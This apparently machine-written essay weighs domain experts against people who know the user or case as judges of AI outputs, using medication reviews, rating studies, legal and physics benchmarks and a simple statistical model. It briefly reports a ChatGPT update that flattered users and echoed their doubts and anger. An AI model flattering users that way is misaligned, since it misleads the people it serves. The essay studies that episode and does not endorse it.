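# Should AI outputs be judged by domain experts or by people who know the case?

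## The question and a simple model of it

Training in the field helps a person check an AI system's work, and so does familiarity with the particular task and the person it is for. Few people have much of both, so the choice between them comes up whenever a developer hires people to rate an AI system's answers or someone has to approve an answer before anyone acts on it.

Medication review is a convenient example. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran a large language model (LLM) over the health records of patients in north-west England, and an experienced clinician graded its advice on 277 of the patients. One was a frail woman of 80 who had chronic kidney disease as well as heart failure and coronary heart disease. She had come off aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and beta blockers nine months earlier,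 and the LLM recommended restarting them all.

Suppose that two people could check this draft: a pharmacologist who has never met the woman, and the family doctor who has treated her for ten years. The pharmacologist knows more about how each drug affects weak kidneys and how the four act together. The family doctor knows why she stopped. Perhaps the tablets made her dizzy and she fell, or perhaps she decided that she had had enough of tablets. The clinician in the study was able to reject the LLM's advice because the record contained a code for frailty, but a conversation about what she wanted would have left no such code.

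The same LLM also made a quite different kind of mistake. In three patients, it mistook Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, for a calcium channel blocker, an opioid or a product containing clopidogrel. A pharmacologist can see that error without knowing anything about the patient, but a daughter who has managed her mother's tablets for years would probably miss it.

### Two kinds of knowledge

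Domain expertise is trained knowledge of a field that applies to any case in it. Case context means the facts about one task, user, patient or codebase, which people usually gather over time. A context holder is someone who knows these facts, such as the user, the patient's regular doctor or the developer in charge of a project. A context-blind judge sees only the request and the AI output.

Earlier research on human judgment made similar distinctions. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information*, a study of electronic health records, adopts a theory that divides clinical decisions into two skills. It gives the example of a diabetic patient whose blood glucose is rising. A clinician needs knowledge of the disease to understand the rise, and knowledge of the patient to find out that the patient's caretaker has fallen ill and connect that with the glucose.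 In business forecasting, *The need for contextual and technical knowledge in judgmental forecasting* (Sanders and Ritzman, 1992) compared practitioners who knew their products with students who knew forecasting technique. On 22 real-world time series, the practitioners did better in almost all comparisons. However, the practitioners' "contextual" knowledge included general experience of the industry, which carries over from one product to the next and so counts as domain expertise as defined here.

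The line between expertise and knowledge of the case is easy to misplace in medicine too. One patient in Normand and colleagues' paper was prescribed both ramipril 2.5 mg and ramipril 1.25 mg, and the LLM recommended stopping the smaller one as a duplicate. The intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. A pharmacology textbook might not mention this, but a British prescriber would recognise it in any patient, so it counts as expertise.

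Crossing the two kinds of knowledge gives four kinds of judge.

| | Knows the case | Does not know the case |
|---|---|---|
| **More domain expertise** | A specialist who has followed the patient for years | The pharmacologist who has never met her; a physician who grades AI answers to strangers' questions |
| **Less domain expertise** | The family doctor, next to a pharmacologist; the daughter; the patient herself | A member of the public whom a developer pays to compare two answers |

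The family doctor's place in the table is relative, since any doctor has a good deal of medical training. American hospitals staff their wards with doctors from three of the table's cells. Stevens, Nyweide and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Hospital Resource Use and Outcomes*, compared elderly patients treated by hospitalists (generalists who work almost entirely in hospitals), by their own primary care doctors, and by covering doctors who were neither. They describe the arrangements as trade-offs "between familiarity with the patient and expertise in hospital care". They measured outcomes such as deaths and readmissions, which depend on much besides a doctor's judgment.

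### Where people judge AI work

Much of the judging happens during training. Developers pay annotators to label or rate AI outputs. An annotator reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and training then makes the system more likely to give answers like it. The annotator usually knows nothing about the person who wrote the request. Users' own reactions can also enter training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one of its reward signals.

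In specialised fields, developers and researchers often score AI outputs with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), a clinician writes the criteria for each task and weights them from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and a second clinician reviews the list. The first clinician and three AI models then score the answers. If at least two of the models' scores differ from the clinician's on a criterion, the clinician reviews it and makes the final decision. *Health-SCORE* (2026) also uses rubric scores to train models, then tests them against criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides whether each answer meets those criteria. Expertise shapes the whole procedure, but the only information about the patient comes from the written conversation.

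In software, by contrast, the person who makes the final decision is almost by definition a context holder. An AI agent proposes its code changes in a pull request, and a maintainer, a developer responsible for that codebase, decides whether to merge them. Hospitals tend to give the final decision to an expert. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026) reports that Chinese standards make pharmacists the primary reviewers of prescriptions, and that researchers are now testing LLMs as their assistants.

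### Accuracy, agreement and satisfaction

Accuracy is how closely a judge's ratings follow the true quality of what they rate. Psychologists commonly express it as a correlation. In studies that use the lens model, a framework for research on judgment, a judge sees a few cues about each case and makes an estimate, and the researcher correlates the estimates with a criterion such as the actual outcome. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) pooled 31 of these studies. In one, three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and the correlation between their ratings and the number of months the patients lived was almost exactly zero. The pathologists may have judged poorly, or survival may depend on things that slides don't show. Any measure of accuracy depends on a reference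 standard, which is whatever the study treats as the true answer, and it is hard to find a good one for a question like "was this the right advice for this woman?"

Researchers therefore often measure agreement, which is easier to get. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) explains the problem with treating agreement as accuracy. When an LLM's label differs from a human's, the LLM may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings, and comparing the labels doesn't show which. The same caution applies to *Health-SCORE*, where the evidence for using GPT-4.1 as a grader is that it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another.

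The opening case has a real counterpart. In many countries pharmacists review patients' medicines and send recommendations to the doctor. *Implementation of pharmacist recommendations following medication reviews in aged care* (Ramsey, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) followed 3,774 such recommendations in Tasmania and found that doctors had fully carried out half of them a year later. In a German trial, *Priority Setting and Influential Factors on Acceptance of Pharmaceutical Recommendations*, physicians refused 301 of 667 recommendations about drugs, or 45%. Some refusals drew on the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Among the 212 refusals in Tasmania for which the doctor gave a reason, 45 came from the resident or the family and 21 concerned a medicine that another prescriber managed. But the most common reason, with 54 mentions, was the doctor's clinical judgment. Neither study checked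 whether the doctor or the pharmacist was right.

User satisfaction is an even less direct measure of whether an answer is right. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 flattered users and went along with their doubts and anger. Users in a small trial before release had seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. Users are context holders, but the episode is only weak evidence against using context holders as judges, because a thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer, and nobody had asked these users whether the answers were right.

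### A simple model

A simple numerical illustration makes the trade-off between the two judges more exact. Its numbers are chosen for convenience.

The model describes a large pool of AI outputs, such as drafted medication changes for many different patients. Their quality is measured on a scale where its variance is 1, and it is the sum of two independent parts. The first, general soundness, is what a competent stranger could assess, such as whether the dose is in range and the drug interaction is real. It accounts for a share *g* of the variance. The second, fit to the case, is whether the change suits this patient, given what she wants and what her doctors have already tried. It accounts for the remaining 1 − *g*.

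The expert reads all of the soundness. Of the fit, the expert reads only a share *h*, which arrives through handover, meaning a letter, summary, profile or conversation that passes case context to someone who lacks it. The context holder reads all of the fit and a share *r* of the soundness. The variance in quality that each of them explains is then

- expert: *g* + *h*(1 − *g*)
- context holder: (1 − *g*) + *rg*

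and the correlation of each judge's ratings with true quality is the square root of that figure.

The square root comes from assuming that each judge reports the expected quality given what he or she has read, without bias or noise. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) shows that the covariance between such a judgment and the truth equals the variance of the judgment. The correlation is this covariance divided by both standard deviations. Since the truth has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation equals the standard deviation of the judgment, which is the square root of its variance. The framework attributes differences between forecasters to the different information they use, whereas older methods attributed them to random error. It combined real forecasts of political events and real guesses of people's weights better than methods based on random error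 did.

To see who wins, it helps to sort the information by who has it. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, treat the quantity of interest as a sum of independent signals, one for each possible group of judges who see it. With two judges there are three signals. Both see *rg* + *h*(1 − *g*), which therefore gives neither an advantage. Only the expert sees (1 − *r*)*g*, and only the context holder sees (1 − *h*)(1 − *g*). The expert is more accurate when the expert's private signal is the larger one, which rearranges to

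*g* > (1 − *h*) / ((1 − *h*) + (1 − *r*)).

Suppose the context holder can assess a quarter of the soundness (*r* = 0.25). With no handover (*h* = 0), the expert is the better judge only if general soundness makes up more than 57% of the variation in quality. If handover conveys half of the fit (*h* = 0.5), this threshold falls to 40%. The correlations with true quality are as follows.

| Share of quality that is general soundness (*g*) | Expert, no handover | Expert, half handed over | Context holder |
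|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

In the middle row, a decent letter is enough to change which judge is better. Help for the context holder instead raises the threshold, to 0.67 with no handover and *r* = 0.5. An annotator with neither advantage, who reads a quarter of the soundness and none of the fit, reaches 0.42 in the bottom row and 0.27 in the top row.

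Correlations may be easier to picture as the chance that a judge picks the better of two outputs drawn at random. If both parts of quality follow a bell curve, a judge whose correlation is *c* picks correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*c*)/π. At *g* = 0.7, the expert without handover is right 82% of the time and the context holder 74%. At *g* = 0.3, the same expert is right 68% of the time and the context holder 84%.

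Agreement between judges can also be misleading. Two experts who judge soundness perfectly but can't judge fit at all will agree completely, yet at *g* = 0.3 their shared rating has a correlation of only 0.55 with the truth. An expert and a context holder may hardly agree at all, even when each is a fairly good judge. At *g* = 0.5 with no handover, their ratings have a correlation of 0.22 with each other, but 0.71 and 0.79 with the truth. If a doctor turns down half of a pharmacist's recommendations, that is roughly the disagreement one would expect between two competent people who know different things, and combining their judgments would clearly help.

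Real judges are less accurate than the table suggests. Across the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues pooled, the average correlation between judgment and criterion was 0.39, or 0.45 after correction for measurement error and similar artefacts. The lens model treats accuracy as roughly the product of three things: how well the available cues predict the outcome, how well the judge weighs them, and how consistently the judge applies those weights. The arithmetic above assumes perfect weighting and consistency, so its figures are upper limits. It also favours experts, who did no better than students in the pooled studies (0.37 against 0.40 before correction, 0.47 against 0.46 after). However, this is a weak comparison of experts with novices, because the two groups mostly judged different things and no students took part in the medical studies.

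The model also assumes, for convenience, that the two scores are independent. One patient in the English study was taking methotrexate with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The LLM correctly identified a dangerous interaction and advised withholding the methotrexate, but missed that this could bring back a serious illness. Whether that advice is good depends on the interaction and the illness together, so adding two separate scores describes such cases poorly.

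### What the model leaves to evidence

The answer depends on four things that arithmetic cannot supply. The first is how much of quality is specific to the case. Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures, of which 25 (14%) were factual errors and 153 (86%) were failures of what they call contextual reasoning. This split does not show that *g* is 0.14, because only 49 of the 153 were plainly failures to adjust a guideline to the individual patient. Another 30 concerned the way British health care works, and many of the rest, such as abruptly stopping a drug that needs tapering, are errors that a pharmacologist would catch without knowing the patient. The count may also miss some case-specific failures, because the clinician saw the same coded record as the LLM, with no free-text notes, and so could not identify failures that only the family doctor would have recognised.

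*g* describes how outputs vary, so it isn't a fixed property of medicine. An AI system that almost never gets the pharmacology wrong leaves little variation in soundness for an expert to detect, however much soundness matters. *g* also differs between users. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) reports safety scores for AI answers to health and money questions, rated on a seven-point scale first without and then with a profile of the user. Adding the profile lowered the scores from 5 to 3 for highly vulnerable users, while scores for users with few vulnerabilities stayed level or rose a little. An LLM did the scoring, and the researchers did not validate its scores against human ratings, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

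The term *h* is the share of the context that can be handed over. In *Establishing Interprofessional Medication Reviews in Home Care Patients*, pharmacists had the complete medication list for 48 of 49 patients, but a list of diagnoses for only 26 and laboratory values for 6. Better paperwork could close those gaps. Whether judges use what they receive is a separate matter. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 LLM judges and found that they could learn from new information but rarely changed their evaluations when the context departed from their prior view. Human specialists have a milder form of the problem. Specialists interviewed by Dutch researchers for *On paper it was a surgical success* agreed that a patient's circumstances matter to the plan of care, but struggled to include them systematically.

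Experts can also pass their knowledge to people who know the case, which would raise *r*. A physician's rubric is one attempt at this, since a grader can apply criteria they could not have written. Another would be an AI adviser that explains the pharmacology to the family doctor. How much of an expert's judgment can be passed on is an empirical question. Whether either judge is biased, the last of the four unknowns, is also an empirical question. Ten years with a patient may teach a doctor a great deal about her and also make it harder to see that an old prescription was a mistake. A bias that varies from case to case lowers a judge's correlation with the truth.

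## The case for domain experts

An outside expert, such as a pharmacologist who has never met the patient, has no earlier decisions in the case to defend. But the main reason to have experts judge AI work is that its errors are hard to spot without training. A language model writes a false sentence about a drug or a contract as fluently as a true one, so an untrained reader has few clues that it is wrong. AI graders can also miss fine distinctions. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), lawyers and AI models graded the same legal reasoning on whether it covered the right issues and decided them correctly. The lawyers were the strictest graders. An AI grader was more lenient because it accepted legal concepts that resembled the right ones but were different.

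Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, apply the argument to people who ask AI systems about diet or mental health. They think the average user may not recognise an inaccuracy or see why a dietary restriction matters. Their experiment compared dietitians and psychologists with AI judges and included no lay people, so it did not test this premise.

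Omissions are even harder for an outsider to notice. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's cough, and the answer explains saline drops and humid air correctly but never mentions that a baby who struggles to breathe needs a doctor. Everything the parent reads is true, so the parent may not realise there is a gap. A paediatrician already knows what the answer must include, and so would see that the warning is missing.

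Experts also have less of a personal stake in the answer. Someone who has described a quarrel with a friend may enjoy reading that the friend was to blame, and a programmer who is behind schedule wants the new code to work. An outside expert gains nothing from either conclusion. Doctors rely on similar reasoning when they send a patient for a second opinion.

In terms of the model above, the points about errors and omissions amount to the claim that *r*, the share of general soundness a context holder can assess, is close to zero in specialised fields. The point about stakes is that context holders are biased.

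A search engine may raise *r* less than one would expect. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *GPQA*, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the question's field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, where guessing would give 25%, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary questions, because Rein and colleagues paid the question writers a bonus when outsiders failed. The study also measured how well people answer questions, and judging someone else's answer can be easier.

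### Experts and lay people on the same answers

Several recent studies had experts and lay people rate the same AI outputs. The most detailed is about emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Two raters with clinical training and 94 members of the public marked the replies for nine behaviours in three groups: soothing the poster, reframing the situation, and endorsing the poster's version of events. In the 60 replies that both experts rated, they agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. By majority vote, the lay raters caught 18 of these (60%), compared with 86% of the instances of soothing. Lay raters also found replies written in the role of a friend about as helpful as those written in the role of a therapist (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4), although the friend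 replies contained more endorsement and less reframing.

With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The experts also found endorsement difficult to rate. Their agreement with each other was 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating about equally well, at 0.41. Averaging removes some of the noise, which raises the second figure, but the result still suggests that lay people as a group noticed much of what the experts did.

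Individual lay raters can badly misjudge a reply. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that in 48% of the conversations where experts had found a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the same reply validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way.

The results in health are similar but rest on small samples. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, collected three chatbots' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum and showed all 90 answers to five physicians and ten lay people. The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than the other chatbots' answers. The lay people rated all three chatbots about equally well. But the physicians scored medical accuracy and potential harm, while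 the lay people scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice, which may explain part of the difference.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) covers advice for people being tracked or harassed through their devices. Experts judged 22 of the AI answers perfect. Participants' ratings of how confidently and easily they could follow the advice did not differ significantly between these answers and the rest. With so few perfect answers, though, the study could well have missed a modest difference.

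In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians checked 150 AI answers to medical questions, and 44% of the answers fell into the low-accuracy group. Lay participants rated answers from this group about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Some of the low-accuracy answers may have been acceptable, because the group included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate.

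Lay people sometimes see a difference between chatbot and physician replies. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients rated both kinds of reply to messages from people with cancer. The panel trusted the chatbot about as much as it trusted the physicians when the messages asked for general information. But when the messages called for a medical decision, 49% of the panel's ratings of the chatbot were "not trustworthy" or "slightly trustworthy", compared with 7% for the physicians.

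Hardly any of this evidence compares expertise with knowledge of the case. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study were reading about other people's quarrels, and those in Afolabi and colleagues' study were reading about other people's symptoms. Both groups lacked both kinds of knowledge, so they belong in the bottom right cell of the table in the previous section. The studies therefore support the view that an expert stranger is a better judge than an untrained stranger. The person who wrote the post or has the symptoms might do better or worse than either.

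### Professors who preferred the AI

An outside expert with no stake in the individual case may still have a stake in the profession. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a 2023 version of ChatGPT with a question-and-answer book about inflammatory bowel disease written mostly by specialists. Three specialists found the book's answers more accurate, while three patients with the disease found ChatGPT's more accurate. The specialists may have been right, but they were among the paper's authors and were judging the work of colleagues in their field. Shekar and colleagues found that experts rated AI answers more highly when they did not know the source.

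Hiding the source of an answer reduces this problem. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors of contract law from 14 American law schools. The professors wrote questions of the kind that students bring to office hours, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had written. Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 at a similar length. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of unlabelled answers, choosing the one they would rather give to a student.

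The 16 professors chose the AI answer over a colleague's about 75% of the time, and every one of them preferred the AI answers overall. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, against 12.1% of their colleagues' answers, and for individual professors the figure ranged from 1% to almost 40%. The professors were told to spend about three minutes on each answer and do no research, so the AI answers were compared with their quick answers, not their best work. Longer answers tended to win, but length and other features of style explained only part of the AI systems' lead.

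When lay people prefer AI advice, that is not in itself a sign of poor judgment or of being fooled by fluent writing. Participants in *Objection Overruled!* (2024) were more willing to act on legal advice from an LLM than on advice from lawyers when they didn't know the source. Law professors also preferred AI answers when the source was hidden, although the questions were different and the models newer.

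### How expert-graded evaluations work

Developers use experts' judgments mainly through rubrics and direct comparisons. *HealthBench*, which Arora, Wei and colleagues released in 2025, uses rubrics. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians helped build it. For each conversation, physicians write criteria for what a good reply should do and what it should avoid, and give each criterion between −10 and +10 points. An AI model then replies to the last message in the conversation, and a second model checks the reply against every criterion. The score is the points the reply earns minus the points it loses for mistakes, divided by the highest possible total. For example, a reply that earns 12 of 20 possible points but makes a mistake worth −4 scores 8 out of 20, or 40%.

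The physicians finish their work before the AI model writes anything. This supports the argument about omissions, because they have already listed what a reply should contain. It also means that they cannot penalise a mistake they did not foresee.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models' work with that of professionals. Professionals from 44 occupations turn pieces of their own work into tasks, supply the necessary files and produce the finished work themselves. An AI model attempts the same task. Other professionals in the occupation then compare the two unlabelled versions and choose the better one. They can consider anything they notice, but their choice alone doesn't show which feature of the work decided it.

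*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison on 30 legal tasks. The tasks came from a private collection of commercial legal work, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour, and had rubrics written by legal experts. Claude Opus 4.6 completed each task under instructions to make the work excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the outputs. For each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs. This gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences.

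The lawyers' preferences matched the intended ranking far better than their rubric scores did. When the researchers pooled the judgments on each task and ranked the three levels, the average correlation with the intended ranking was 0.91 for preferences and 0.15 for rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for rubric scoring. The rubrics did poorly partly because about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

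There are good reasons to doubt that this settles the matter in favour of comparisons. The better outputs were usually longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote some pairs to reverse which output was longer, and estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better output. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, adds that the instructions moved all aspects of quality up or down together. Real answers differ in which issues they address, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. Nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers either. The experiment shows that lawyers can recognise a general difference in quality at a glance, but it is less informative about whether they would catch a single wrong clause in an otherwise excellent draft.

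### How often experts agree

If experts can judge how good an answer really is, they should agree to some extent. Some of the available figures give the percentage of cases in which judges make the same choice between two options, which would be about 50% if they were guessing. Others use the coefficients κ and α, which correct for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

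In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) took 70 questions about medicines that doctors had sent to a German drug information centre and gave them to ChatGPT 3.5. Three physicians then checked the answers for factual errors. The physician with one year of experience found errors in 46% of the answers, the one with four years in 33%, and the clinical pharmacologist with 23 years in 56%. All three still agreed that the centre's own answers were better overall.

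| Judges | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two lawyers, *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* | Legal reasoning, against a structured list of issues | α = 0.87 |
| Two clinically trained raters, Chi and colleagues | Soothing, reframing and endorsement | κ = 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |
| Three physicians, Krichevsky and colleagues | Whether an answer contains a factual error | α = 0.49 |
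| Professionals in the same occupation, *GDPval* | Which of two pieces of work is better | 71% |
| Contracts professors, Salinas and colleagues | Which answer to give a student | 65–77%, depending on the type of question |
| Practising lawyers, Yang and colleagues | Which of two outputs is better | 66% match with the majority of their peers |

Salinas and colleagues take their figures as evidence that the professors share a professional standard. Some of the agreement arises because the professors all favoured the AI. Two professors who each independently chose the AI answer three times in four would agree 62.5% of the time. The 65% agreement on hypothetical cases is barely above that, while the 77% on questions about legal policy is clearly higher.

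In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers' pooled judgments produced a near-perfect ranking, but individual lawyers were much less reliable. A single lawyer chose the intended better output 67% of the time and agreed with the majority 66% of the time. Because the majority was usually right, one would expect these rates to be similar if most of the disagreement was noise. A developer who can afford several experts per answer can manage this noise by pooling their judgments. Adding more experts doesn't help with a mistake they all share, such as a preference for length or ignorance of the same fact about the case.

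### What self-contained tasks leave out

Nearly all of these evaluations use tasks that a stranger can understand completely. Physicians who write criteria for *HealthBench* know the patient only from the conversation. *GDPval* supplies the relevant files with each task, and the clients in *JudgmentBench* are hypothetical. Salinas and colleagues excluded references to any one course's lectures or slides from both the human and the AI answers, so that professors from different law schools could compare them fairly. A student's own professor might know that the class hasn't reached the doctrine in question, or that this student has misread the same case twice.

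Benchmark tasks are self-contained for practical reasons. Many people must be able to grade them, and a grader can't spend ten years with a patient first. But if a task contains everything there is to know, the answers can hardly differ in how well they suit facts outside it. In the model, this pushes *g*, the share of quality that is general soundness, close to 1, which nearly guarantees that the expert is the better judge. The success of expert judges on these tasks therefore cannot show that case context is unimportant in ordinary use, because the designers removed that context before the judging began.

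Taking queries from real work only partly solves this. In Krichevsky and colleagues' study, 68 of the 70 queries concerned a particular patient, and the judges' definition of quality included attention to that patient's circumstances. The judges still saw only what the inquiring doctor had written down, so they had the same limitation as the clinician in Normand and colleagues' study, who saw only the coded record.

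### When the experts' answer is wrong

An expert's answer key can also be wrong about the field itself. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A world expert in the right area could do a typical one in about a day or less. The researchers ran several AI agents on the problems and at first marked the best one, GPT-6 Astra, wrong on several. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

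Mistakes like these in an answer key matter more as AI systems improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of problems and the model is wrong on different ones. If the model is wrong on 40% of problems, the key is wrong in about one in eleven of their disagreements. If the model is wrong on 2%, the key is wrong in two out of three, so most of the answers that an evaluator marked wrong by trusting the key would be correct.

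*TheoPhysEval* also shows how narrow expertise can be. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, and specialists in one area would often not know another's terminology. A physicist who judges a calculation from a distant branch may be closer to the skilled outsiders in *GPQA* than to an expert.

Defenders of expert judges reply that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A mathematician can follow a proof that she would never have found, and the physicists recognised their own errors once they had a reason to look. The law professors provide some evidence for this too. Salinas and colleagues measured each professor's skill by the success of their own answers and tested whether the more skilled professors were better at recognising good answers. They found no significant trend, and professors whose own answers usually lost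 recognised good answers about as well as those whose answers usually won. With only 16 professors, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

This reply is convincing when the AI system writes out its reasoning and the expert has time to go through it. The physicists rechecked their work because two definite answers disagreed. If a wrong key had happened to match a wrong AI answer, they would have had no reason to look. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically spent about two minutes on a comparison, which is too short to check a legal argument step by step. Even a careful check covers only the steps from premises to conclusion. If an AI system reasons that an 80-year-old patient should restart her statin because she has heart disease and no recorded objection to the drug, a pharmacologist can confirm that the conclusion follows without finding out whether the patient objects.

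## The case for people who know the task and the user

People who want AI outputs judged by those who know the task and the user argue that an output's quality depends on the purpose of the person who asks for it, and that this person rarely writes the whole purpose down. For example, only a patient, or someone who has talked with her, knows what she would object to.

Suppose a man asks an AI system for a letter to his mother's landlord about damp in her flat. A housing lawyer comparing two drafts will probably prefer the one that cites the landlord's legal duties and sets a deadline. The man may prefer the milder one, because his mother has rented from this landlord for twenty years, pays well below the market rate and wants to stay. He didn't mention this in his request because it didn't occur to him that anyone would need it. Similarly, a software maintainer may turn down working code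 because she knows the project is about to drop the feature it improves.

Some of what the man knows is fact, such as the rent, which the lawyer could have learned by asking. But how much his mother would put up with to stay on good terms with the landlord is for her to decide, and legal training doesn't make the lawyer a better judge of it. In the model's terms, the fit of an output depends partly on what the person wants. Context holders can still be wrong. The mother may expect a mild letter to get the wall repaired, while the lawyer would know that landlords generally ignore mild letters. Users also sometimes give high ratings to answers that harm them.

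### Hayek's man on the spot

The classic version of this argument comes from economics, in Hayek's case against central planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek accepted that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose them. But he argued that much useful knowledge is not scientific. It concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", and almost everyone has some that nobody else has. One of his examples is a shipper who has no better theory of shipping than anyone else but earns a living by knowing which cargo steamers would otherwise sail half empty and filling them.

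Hayek thought that having people report their knowledge to a planner would fail. To compile statistics, a planner has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be important to a particular decision. Circumstances also change from day to day, and the planner doesn't know how important each person's aims are to that person. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decision, or at least take an active part in it.

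Hayek also saw that the man on the spot knows too little about everything else. In a market, prices make up for this. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. People who judge AI outputs have no such signal. For example, a family doctor reading an AI system's medication plan has no number that sums up the pharmacology she doesn't know. Hayek's argument therefore gives a strong reason to involve people who know the case, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone. The argument is also about how an economy uses its resources, and he offered no measurements of how accurately anyone judges.

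### When the AI supplies the expertise

A newer argument is that AI progress has given AI systems much of the general expertise a human expert would bring to checking their work, as GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on *TheoPhysEval* suggests. But they often lack the facts of the case, such as why the 80-year-old woman stopped taking her tablets.

As AI systems make fewer general errors, *g* falls, which could favour context holders. Suppose general soundness contributes 0.7 to the variance in quality and fit to the case contributes 0.3. If a better AI system cuts the first figure to 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged, *g* drops from 0.7 to 0.25. The correlation between the expert's ratings and true quality then falls from 0.84 to 0.50 without handover, while the context holder's rises from 0.69 to 0.90. The remaining errors will probably be subtler and harder for a context holder to notice,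 but even one who can't assess soundness at all would reach 0.87. However, a correlation is a poor guide to rare disasters, so a hospital might still want a pharmacologist to read every plan if one in ten thousand would kill someone.

One objection is that AI systems can gather context too. An agent with access to a user's files and a memory of past conversations may have information about the case that the user has forgotten. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) raise this objection against Hayek. They model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a chain of cafés. If only the local manager can know the neighbourhood's tastes, the firm does better when she also owns the ovens, because ownership gives her more reason to learn what customers want. AI can turn that knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, and the advantages of coordination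 then favour central control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that a machine learning system with Walmart's sales data could now be better than Hayek's shopkeeper at identifying which customer loves peppermint ice cream.

Their model is about who has an incentive to invest, but the point about data also applies to judging, especially for facts that leave a record. A till records every tub of ice cream sold, whereas a conversation about whether an old woman wants more tablets may leave nothing in her file. An agent could ask her, but it would then be relying on her for the context, and she would still be well placed to check whether the plan respected her answer.

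AI systems also use the context they have imperfectly. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) compares the safety of advice from eight models that accept both images and text. Access to the user's background raised every model's average score on all five dimensions of safety, but even the strongest models rarely scored 5 on any dimension. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) also found models weak at adjusting to the user. It suggests that models could infer a user's background from earlier chats, but does not test this.

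### The same advice for different users

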